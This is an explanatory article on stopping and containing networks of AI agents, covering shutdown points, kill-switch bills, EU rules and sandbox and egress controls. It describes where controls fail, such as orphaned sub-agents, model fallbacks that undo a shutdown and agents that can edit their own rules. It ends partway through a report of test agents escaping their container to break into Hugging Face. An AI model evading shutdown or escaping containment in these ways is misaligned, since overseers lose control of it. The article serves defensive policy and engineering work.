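# Controlling networks of AI agents that have no single off switch

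## What an agent network is and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. An agent network consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one party runs them all. Businesses use agents to write software, process insurance claims and negotiate prices, and some of those agents have begun to launch other agents or interact with agents that belong to someone else. Switching off one agent on one computer is easy, but a person who wants to stop a whole network may own only part of it and may not know where the rest is.

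Public debate about this problem often focuses on the kill switch, a mechanism meant to halt a system immediately when a human orders it. Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-security company Evoke Security, thinks a universal kill switch is close to impossible today. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, he compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide and advises each firm to control its own agents and defend itself against others. That advice leaves much unresolved, because even a firm's own agents usually depend on machines and services that other companies run.

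### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by the loop. Under this definition, a chatbot that answers one question is not an agent. Neither is a program that calls a model at fixed points in a fixed sequence, because it cannot change its approach when a step goes wrong.

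The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into actions and can withhold them. If the model produces a request to send an email, the harness sends the email, feeds the mail server's reply back to the model and begins the next turn. It can also hold the email until a person approves it, so many firms put their approval checkpoints in the harness. Tools are whatever the harness lets the model use, such as a browser, a database, a payment form or a terminal for running code. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the software that supplies tools and memory, but the distinction matters little for questions of control.

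A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness stores notes and a record of earlier steps and supplies them with each call. If someone stops an agent and restarts it with this memory intact, it will resume the same plan, including whatever was wrong with it.

Credentials are the keys and passwords that let an agent act at a bank or on a supplier's website. They carry the authority of the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Some firms let several agents share one service account. Reid and colleagues object to this because nobody can then tell which principal is behind an action. Sharing also makes it harder to stop a single agent, because withdrawing the credential cuts off every other program that uses the account.

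These parts rarely run in the same place. The model may run in its vendor's data centre, the harness in a rented cloud account, and the memory in a database somewhere else. IT Brew raises the question of who gets to shut off an agent that comes inside business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Often each has an off switch, and the two switches do different things.

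### How agents join into a network

The simplest network grows from a single agent, called an orchestrator, which starts sub-agents to do parts of a job and collects their results. Coding products already do this routinely, with several sub-agents working on different parts of a program at the same time. The orchestrator also gives the sub-agents some of its own authority, which engineers call delegation.

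Agents can also send each other messages, in ordinary prose or in a fixed format with named fields. They can affect each other without messages too, through shared files, calendars or code. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list, found nothing and created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it was not there. Stopping o3 on the second day would not have helped much, because the error was already in the file system.

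Links between companies need common technical standards. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a uniform way to reach outside tools and data. Google's A2A protocol, from 2025, standardises messages between agents. These protocols make contact possible but don't give either side any power over the other. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) points out that most software for building multi-agent systems assumes that one organisation owns every agent and writes all the instructions. A company can't write instructions into the prompt of an agent that belongs to another firm.

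### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort networks into three tiers by the least amount of governance that any two agents in an interaction share. Who can intervene depends on the tier.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their permissions, keeps the logs and can stop any of them without asking anyone. A vendor-hosted agent still falls in this tier, because the report treats the customer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

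Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The report compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries accept a common framework. Each organisation can stop only its own agents. The shared framework governs exchanges between different organisations' agents through contract terms and the platform where they meet, so a marketplace operator can reject a malformed order or suspend a participant.

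In an open environment, agents interact without any one body governing them all. A firm can restrict its own agents or refuse to deal with agents it doesn't know. Firms can also agree on voluntary standards, such as how an agent proves its identity, but these apply only to the firms that adopt them. Nobody has the authority to order all the agents shut down, and Reid and colleagues list this lack of central authority among the conditions that make failures more likely.

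The report's claim that an organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy seems slightly too simple, given its own warning about customer service. A firm may build an agent to talk to human customers, classify it under singular governance, and then find that some customers are sending agents of their own. The firm's network then includes agents it cannot govern, although it made no decision to include them.

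A network under singular governance can also lack a single point of control in practice. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports from VentureBeat's own research that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once, and that 21% of enterprises cannot stop runaway agent spending in real time. These companies have full legal authority over their agents but lack a working control that reaches all of them.

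### How common such networks are

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely built systems to link them. Coding tools were the main exception. When customer-facing systems combined several agents, one typically handed the query to a specialist agent and dropped out, so often only one was active at a time. This is good evidence about practice, but it comes from a small group, as only ten people are thanked in the report for these consultations.

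Surveys give higher numbers. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) describes a poll of 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026, in which 15% reported scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments and 42% were still testing small numbers of agents. Databricks, which sells a platform for building agents, found that use of multi-agent workflows on it grew 327% in four months, according to Computer Weekly's *Uso de sistemas multiagente creció 327%, revela Databricks*. The same research, which drew on data from more than 20,000 organisations, found that only 19% had agents in production, usually in a limited form, so the growth could have started from a very low base.

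People disagree partly because they count different things. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* illustrates the Databricks figure with a financial firm where separate agents work out what a customer wants, retrieve documents and check compliance. Reid and colleagues would probably see this as a series of hand-offs, with little of the back-and-forth that makes networks hard to control. An organisation can also have many agents without having a network. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports that Salesforce and Deloitte surveyed 1,050 IT decision-makers and found an average of 12 agents per organisation with over 1,000 employees, but those agents may never interact.

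Many of the agents in use also run only briefly without human intervention, or did until recently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on interviews with 20 deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. It found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, as cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). The survey predates this year's models, so agents may already run for longer than that figure suggests.

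Examples of networks that cross company lines are the hardest to find. Ruan and Zhang write that agents already form supply chains across organisations, but they work for a blockchain foundation and propose a blockchain system to govern such agents, so their claim needs independent support. Reid and colleagues describe a more modest case, in which agents from the company Pactum negotiate on behalf of Walmart with suppliers who are still represented by humans. A purchase with agents on both sides is therefore a small step beyond current practice, and it is useful to think through before it becomes common.

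### A purchase and an order to stop

Suppose a manufacturer needs 400 electric motors and gives the job to a purchasing orchestrator, which starts three sub-agents. A negotiating agent bargains with a regular supplier's agent under a standing contract between the two companies. A search agent looks for cheaper offers and is talking on an open marketplace with an agent whose owner nobody at the firm knows. A payments agent has instructed the bank to pay the supplier a $20,000 deposit, which the bank shows as pending. The finance manager then notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and orders a stop.

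The purchase involves all three tiers. The firm alone governs its four agents. It has a contract with the supplier but shares no rules with the marketplace agent.

The finance manager would probably press the orchestrator's stop button first. The harness would then end the orchestrator's loop, but the three sub-agents may well carry on. Unless the system has recursive shutdown, which passes the stop order down to them, each becomes an orphaned agent, one that keeps running after the agent or person that started it has stopped. Even if all four agents halt, the bank still has the instruction it received. A stop can act in at least seven separate places.

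| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What it leaves running | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Further planning by agents that call this model | Scripts already under way, agents on other models, the pending payment | The model's vendor; the firm, for its own account |
| Harness | The agent's loop and any action not yet released | Sub-agents with their own harnesses, requests already sent | The firm, or the vendor of a hosted agent |
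| Host machine | Every process on that machine, including scripts the agent launched | Sub-agents and jobs on other machines | The firm's IT staff or its cloud provider |
| Credentials | New actions at services that check the withdrawn credential | The loop itself, work that needs no credential, deals already made | The firm's identity administrators, or the service that issued the credential |
| Network | Messages and tool calls on the blocked route | Work inside the machine, traffic on other routes, outside agents | The firm at its own gateway; other companies at theirs |
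| Receiving service | Orders and messages that the service refuses | Every agent, free to try another service | The supplier or the marketplace operator |
| Payment system | A transfer that has not yet settled | Every agent, and any duty to pay for the motors | The bank or payment provider |

A stop at the model service leaves the agents that use that service unable to plan, but it does not reach agents that use another one. In the Databricks data that Computer Weekly describes, 77% of companies used two or more families of models, so the payments agent may run on a different vendor's model from the orchestrator. If the vendor shuts a model down for everyone, it also cuts off customers who had nothing to do with the motors.

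Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or permission already granted, is more precise, but it takes effect only where a system checks again. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 midway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. IT Brew reports that Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire on their own. With these, an orphaned agent eventually loses its access even if everyone has forgotten it exists, but this is little help to a finance manager who needs to stop a pending payment.

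Sherlock also suggests sending agents' tool calls through a gateway, where staff can inspect them for unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in their rate. The manufacturer could also use the gateway to cut off all three sub-agents from one place, provided none of them has another outside connection. Cutting them off would not recall anything that had already gone through.

Once the instruction to pay the deposit has left the firm, nothing in the first five rows of the table can stop it, so the finance manager should call the bank before looking for sub-agents. Payment companies are starting to build systems that identify purchases made by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the transaction. They can use that information when deciding whether to block a payment, but blocking it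 does not stop the agent that requested it.

The manufacturer can stop communicating with the marketplace agent, but only the agent's owner, the company that hosts it, or the company that supplies its model could halt it. The manufacturer doesn't know who any of them are.

### Stopping, preventing, undoing, answering

Besides stopping the agents, the finance manager wants to keep the deposit from going out. That means preventing an action, which the bank can do while every agent is still running. If the negotiating agent has already accepted the supplier's terms, she wants the order undone. Afterwards, she will want to know who is accountable for the mistake.

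Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. A firm might halt all four agents within a second and still owe money for 400 motors. The halt might even make things worse if it comes after the agents place an order but before they send a correction.

An agent's action is hardest to undo once another company is involved. Reid and colleagues call this problem cross-boundary irreversibility. When an agent has committed its firm to a deal, the firm cannot reverse it alone and needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts. The supplier may already have shipped the motors. One remedy in their report is a clearance period, a delay before a transaction becomes final, during which either principal can intervene. However, the firm and its supplier have to agree on the clearance period before the mistake happens, and in the open marketplace there may be nobody to make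 that agreement with.

Holding someone to account requires attribution, which means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which principal is responsible for it. In this purchase, the agents did what their instructions allowed, but a person had set the wrong limit, and good records would show that. Although the records would not recover the money, they would establish whether the firm or its software vendor should bear the loss, and might lead the next person to check the limit.

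### Three kinds of control and six positions

Perimeter control limits where an agent runs and what it can reach, whatever it is doing. For example, the manufacturer could block every connection from the search agent's machine except those the agent needs to read marketplace listings.

Action-level control relies on a policy-scoped action boundary, which is a rule about what an agent may do for a given task and context. Software checks each action against the rule before the action takes effect. For example, a rule could let the payments agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 and block larger payments.

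Behaviour-based control means monitoring what an agent does over time and restricting it when it behaves in ways its operators don't expect. If the negotiating agent usually sends five messages an hour and suddenly sends five hundred, it might lose the ability to place orders until a person investigates.

Each kind needs an enforcement point, a place in the system where software or a person can refuse an action before it takes effect. The harness, the gateway and the bank can all serve as one.

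People who work on the problem disagree about which of six approaches to rely on. Some want the law to require a working shutdown capability. Others would give priority to containing agents inside a perimeter, to setting rules for each action, or to monitoring agents and gradually tightening restrictions. Some want every agent to be identifiable, with a person or company liable for it. Others would build rules into the infrastructure that agents share, partly because decentralised computing and agents that hold their own money could leave no operator to receive a shutdown order.

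## The case for a required shutdown capability

People who want the law to require a working shutdown capability argue that it is needed in case every other control fails. A rule about what an agent may do helps only if someone foresaw the action, and monitoring helps only if someone recognises the behaviour as abnormal, but a person can halt a system without knowing what is wrong with it. They conclude that a named human should always be able to stop a powerful AI system, and that the means of stopping it should exist before anyone needs them.

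The argument for a legal duty is that companies gain little from building a good stop mechanism voluntarily. It earns nothing in normal operation, and testing it interrupts work that customers have paid for. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, had forecast 60%. It sells data-security products, so it benefits from concern about the problem. The 79% figure is far above VentureBeat's 21% for runaway spending. The two surveys asked different questions, but one plausible explanation is that many firms think they can stop their agents but have never tested whether they can.

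Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that no existing law guarantees that anyone can shut down the most powerful systems. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself. He thinks it would set an emergency baseline for developers and give customers something they could verify, where today they rely on vendors' assurances. Buyers of a kill switch also have only the vendor's word for what it can stop until someone outside the company has tested it on a running network. They should ask which of the seven stopping places in the motor purchase it covers.

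Supporters of a required shutdown capability do not all want the same thing. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". Supporters disagree mainly about whether the company or the government should decide when to use the switch.

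### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product built on such a system. A company would be covered only if it also offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

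Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), to cut off users, to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk, and to shut the whole system down. For agent networks, the ability to suspend a pattern of use may be the most valuable, because a vendor could suspend a group of agents spread over many accounts without closing the model to everybody else.

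The company could use these abilities whenever it chose. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could also order it to use them if a "covered incident" had occurred. An order would not have to wait for deaths, because the bill's definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The definition also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

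After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's operating records and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then check this by audit or inspection. Breaking the law would cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

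The bill has two weaknesses even by its supporters' standards. It requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but does not explicitly require them to practice using it, and the audit comes only after an order. Officials could write tests into the rule, but if they didn't, a company might not discover that its switch was broken until an emergency. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion could cover a breach like the one at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when agents leave the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion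 still applies.

In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu said that continuing break-ins by AI agents had made the AI Kill Switch Act urgent (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in committee at the end of that month, according to the legislation-tracking website PolicyRisk (*AI Kill Switch Act*). As of December 2026 it has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

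### Other proposals and the European stop button

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants to require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. His AI Emergency Button Act would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected and proposed a bipartisan study committee. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean more delay. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later, and neither has become law.

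California has gone further towards government control of the switch. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order telling a state agency to convene experts and recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones. An independent organisation would continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), a duty the federal bill does not contain. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) explains that the order did not itself require a switch but asked agencies to report on feasibility by 16 November. The order was a partial reversal for Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

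The agencies' report recommended that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state would have this power for cases where the company refuses to act. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency, the legal test is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. Under the federal bill, by contrast, the incident must already have occurred.

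Independent verification would be worth little if the verifier depended on the developer's goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts, so California has no shutdown power and no penalty for lacking a switch. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December.

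Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. This is closer to the idea of a named human than the American bills are. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. However, the duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

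Article 14 covers high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, regardless of model size, while the American bills focus on powerful models for any use. Requiring a "safe state" is also more demanding than requiring a system to "shut down", because stopping at the wrong moment can leave a mistaken order uncorrected.

### A working stop, in order

Stopping a whole network of agents takes several steps. In the motor purchase, the finance manager wants to halt an orchestrator and three sub-agents while a $20,000 deposit is pending. Her firm could proceed as follows.

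1. Refuse new work. The harness accepts no more jobs and prevents every agent from starting another. Otherwise the orchestrator might treat a halted sub-agent as a fault and launch a replacement.
2. Signal the sub-agents. The harness passes the order to the negotiating, search and payments agents. Each one finishes or abandons its current step, passes the order to anything it has started, and reports back.
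3. Cut model access. The firm disables its accounts with its model vendors, so that an agent that missed the signal can no longer plan. If the payments agent uses a different vendor's model, the firm must do this twice.
4. Withdraw credentials. Administrators revoke the agents' logins at the bank, the supplier and the marketplace. This stops a leftover script that needs a login but no model.
5. Block the network. The gateway drops all traffic from the agents' machines, including traffic that needs no login.
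6. Settle pending actions. Staff list everything that has left the firm but is not yet final, and decide whether to cancel it, reverse it or let it go through. They ask the bank to withhold the deposit, ask the supplier to hold the order, and withdraw any open offers on the marketplace.
7. Verify silence. Staff look for model use, login attempts, network traffic or running programs that would indicate an agent still at work.

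Recursive shutdown, which the second step relies on, needs a record of which agent started which. Each harness keeps a list of the agents it has launched. When a shutdown order arrives, the harness forwards it to every agent on the list and confirms its own halt only after they have all confirmed theirs. For example, if the search agent has launched two helpers to read listings and one doesn't reply, the search agent's harness reports one helper missing, and the orchestrator's harness passes that on to the finance manager. If each harness confirmed as soon as its own agent had halted, the finance manager would be told that everything had stopped while the helper was still running.

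The firm withdraws credentials after sending the signal because an agent may need them to halt cleanly. The negotiating agent, for instance, could use its login to retract an offer that the supplier hasn't yet accepted. But if an agent is doing serious damage, the firm should cut the agent's credentials and connections immediately and accept a messier clean-up.

The call to the bank also has to happen during the first step, not the sixth. A colleague should make it using a human employee's access, because the firm is about to disable the agent's.

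Verifying a shutdown takes longer than people might expect, because an idle agent looks the same as a stopped one. If the search agent checks the marketplace once a day, staff can conclude almost nothing from an hour without traffic. They should also rely on the model vendors' and the gateway's records, because a faulty agent's own report that it has stopped is weak evidence.

### When the signal fails

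A firm can limit in advance the harm from a failed shutdown. One method is a lifespan limit, under which the host machine ends each agent after a fixed time unless a person renews it. An agent that never receives a stop order then still ends when its time runs out. But a missed or lost renewal also ends an agent that was doing useful work.

How long a network can run under a time limit depends on how the limit applies to new agents. Suppose each agent may run for one hour, and agents can start others down to four levels below the orchestrator. If every new agent gets a fresh hour, each can start another just before it expires, and the last may still be running almost five hours after the first began. With no limit on levels, the chain could continue indefinitely. If new agents instead inherit their parent's expiry time, the whole network ends within one hour.

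Capping the number of agents keeps the search for orphaned ones manageable. A limit of five sub-agents per agent is looser than it sounds, because an orchestrator with four levels of sub-agents below it may produce a network of 781 agents (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). A firm would do better to cap the total and have the hosting platform enforce the cap, since no single agent has a count of all the others.

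Some people have also proposed stand-down drills, in which a firm orders a whole team of agents to stop and observes what happens. Staff could measure how long the last agent takes to stop, count the orphaned sub-agents, and list the transactions left half-finished. Testing agents one at a time would miss much of this, because an agent without sub-agents has none to orphan. Drills should also include the people who would be on duty at night or on weekends, since a designated person who can't find the right account provides little control. Drills cost money and disrupt work, so supporters of a legal duty doubt that firms will hold them voluntarily.

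The laws under discussion don't cover most of this sequence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a large model vendor to be able to suspend the manufacturer's account, which is the third step. It would require nothing of the manufacturer, because the manufacturer's revenue doesn't come from AI. Under the EU's AI Act, buying motors isn't a high-risk use. A supporter could fairly reply that lawmakers should focus on catastrophes and leave firms to handle their own mistaken deposits. But even in a catastrophe, someone has to halt the scripts and settle the transactions that remain after the model has stopped.

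### Whether the switch reaches the right agents

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said. One developer's switch cannot stop another developer's model, or a downloaded copy running on someone's own machine.

Supporters have a good argument when a developer keeps its model on servers it controls. Every agent that uses the model sends its requests to those servers, so the developer can cut them all off without finding any of them. Lieu argued that the matter was urgent because these closed-weight models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. The argument does not extend to downloaded copies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials would consider how a company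 releases its weights when they update the definitions, but no definition can give the developer control over a copy on someone else's computer.

If a harness switches to a second vendor's model whenever the first stops responding, an emergency shutdown at the first vendor may interrupt the harness's agents for only a few seconds. Such fallbacks are sensible preparation for an outage, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises firms, in ITPro's article, to avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider and to look for alternative models. To keep a fallback from undoing a shutdown, firms could require a person to approve the switch after an emergency order. The bill's duty to notify users would help if the notice reached someone before the harness changed models.

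Stopping a single agent requires knowing which one to stop. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can access. In response, Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, propose the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, would develop guidelines for discovering agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The bill complements the kill switch proposals that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes alongside it, because without such information about individual agents, a vendor may have to shut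 down a whole model to stop one of them.

### The damage a stop can do

Barlet warns that workflows built around a model could fail if it suddenly became unavailable, and that officials might use the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when export controls in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

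Senator Paul raised the medical version of this objection when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, few if any would, because the revenue threshold excludes almost everyone who only uses AI. A prescription checker that runs on a covered model is a harder case, because the hospital would not have to build a switch but could lose the checker when someone else used one.

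Under the bill's graduated approach, officials would have to consider measures short of shutdown before writing the rule, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. They would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. They could still decide to require none of the alternatives to shutdown, although any emergency order must be proportionate to the incident. The California report's proposal is firmer because it would limit the state to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and have officials lift the order once the danger has passed.

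These limits make a stop less harmful but slower, because somebody has to decide which measure is enough. Preparation reduces this delay more than legal wording does. A hospital that has practised checking prescriptions without the model can tolerate a sudden shutdown, and officials who know that can order one with less hesitation.

### Who may give the order

A government that can halt a company's main product can also threaten to halt it for reasons unrelated to safety. Lieu and Moran's bill offers some protection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, and the Secretary must explain the order to Congress. But the Secretary is also the official who issued the order, and asking for reconsideration does not suspend it. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A company could therefore lose most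 of a week's business before anyone independent looked at the evidence.

Pausing shutdown orders during every appeal would defeat their purpose in a real emergency, so some version of this problem is unavoidable. California's panel also wants orders to take effect at once, but it would let developers seek a temporary injunction from a court and require the state to investigate after every shutdown. Kennedy avoids government abuse by leaving the shutdown decision to the company. But the company must then choose to suspend a product that may earn it hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps on ambiguous evidence and while its competitors keep selling theirs.

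President Trump opposes the broader push for regulation. On 14 September, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, he wrote that strong regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, and he has urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China. These arguments against slowing AI down apply only weakly to a required shutdown capability, because a company could still train and sell whatever it likes until something goes wrong.

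The president's opposition also matters even if Congress passes the bill. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security, who under the bill "may" order a shutdown but doesn't have to. An administration that regards the danger as a hoax could decline to use the power at all. The companies would still have to build the switch, but they would then decide whether to use it, as Kennedy proposes.

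## The case for keeping agents inside a perimeter

Supporters of perimeter control want protection that is in place before anyone orders a shutdown, because the person with the authority to order one may be asleep or unconvinced that it is needed. They would decide in advance where an agent runs and what it can reach, so that an agent that goes wrong can do only limited harm before anyone notices.

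### How a perimeter works

The innermost barrier is usually a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without touching the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel, the core software that controls its hardware and memory. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes it over must still break out of it to reach the host. Virtual machines generally need more memory and start more slowly than containers, which matters to a firm that launches thousands of agents a day.

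Giving agents separate machines and accounts limits what each one can reach. In the motor purchase, the manufacturer could run the payments agent on a separate server and keep the bank login only there. If a malicious marketplace listing tricks the search agent, whoever wrote the listing gains control of a machine that doesn't hold the bank login.

Administrators segment a network by dividing it into zones and putting firewalls between them. A firewall passes or drops traffic according to fixed rules. The aim is to prevent lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine uses it to reach others.

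Outgoing traffic, which engineers call egress, has its own controls. Firms usually block everything by default and keep a list of permitted destinations. All traffic leaves through a gateway, which checks each connection against the list and records it. The search agent's list might contain only three marketplaces. An agent that needs to install software can get it from an internal mirror, a server inside the firm that fetches and stores copies of public software packages, so the agent never contacts the public internet itself.

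These rules have to be stored where the agent can't change them. If the agent's machine enforces the list of destinations, the agent can edit the list by gaining control of the machine.

### The argument for containment

Like a shutdown order, a perimeter works even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. A firewall drops a connection to an unlisted address whether the agent has misread its task, obeyed a malicious message or started pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The designer only has to list what the job requires, and that list is usually much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

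A perimeter also lets a firm limit its losses in advance. If the payments agent can reach only one bank account, which has no overdraft, and the finance manager keeps $30,000 in it, the agent can't spend more than that however badly it behaves.

Containment also makes agents easier to stop, because an orphaned agent that can't leave an enclosed environment will still be there when staff look for it.

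All of this applies only to a firm's own agents, so it does nothing to contain the unknown agent on the marketplace.

### From trusted locations to checked requests

Network security specialists had lost much of their faith in perimeters before AI agents arrived. Companies used to trust almost anything inside the office network, so someone who stole one employee's laptop could often reach files all over the company. Under a newer approach called zero trust, a service checks who is making each request and whether they have permission, wherever the request comes from. Dividing a network into segments still limits the damage from a break-in, but programs inside a segment have to pass the same checks as those outside it.

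Agents make the old problem worse because a useful agent needs connections outside the perimeter. A purchasing agent needs email and access to the bank, and a coding agent needs its firm's code repository. Any of these connections can be used to do harm. The negotiating agent could email the manufacturer's highest acceptable price to the supplier, and a firewall would allow it as an ordinary connection to a permitted mail server. A firm that permits access to a large public website also permits contact with everyone who publishes there. Perimeter control can close a channel or leave it open, but telling good uses of an open channel from bad ones requires rules on each action.

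### The guidance of May 2026

In their joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend several ways to isolate agents. These include segmenting systems so that one agent's failure can't spread, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and keeping agents in enclaves from which they can't write to the logs. The agencies also recommend that firms build agents' infrastructure in a sandboxed environment before deploying any agents.

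In one example of poor segmentation, a customer-support agent relies on a scheduling component from another company. An attacker takes over the component and uses the agent's excessive access to get at customer accounts. Because nothing separates the support agent from the agents that handle billing and refunds, the attacker then moves on to those.

The agencies also want a human to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as outgoing network connections. A person could reasonably approve each new destination, but requiring approval for every connection would make the search agent useless, since it may open hundreds of pages an hour. The agencies also advise firms to test regularly whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including barriers to communication.

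The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept that these measures may fail. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The advice is not legally binding, and it barely covers services shared by many separately isolated agents. A shared service was the weak point in the year's most serious breach, which happened two months later.

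### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through an internal mirror that they all shared, and OpenAI had given many runs the same login for it.

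The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test was also partly impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

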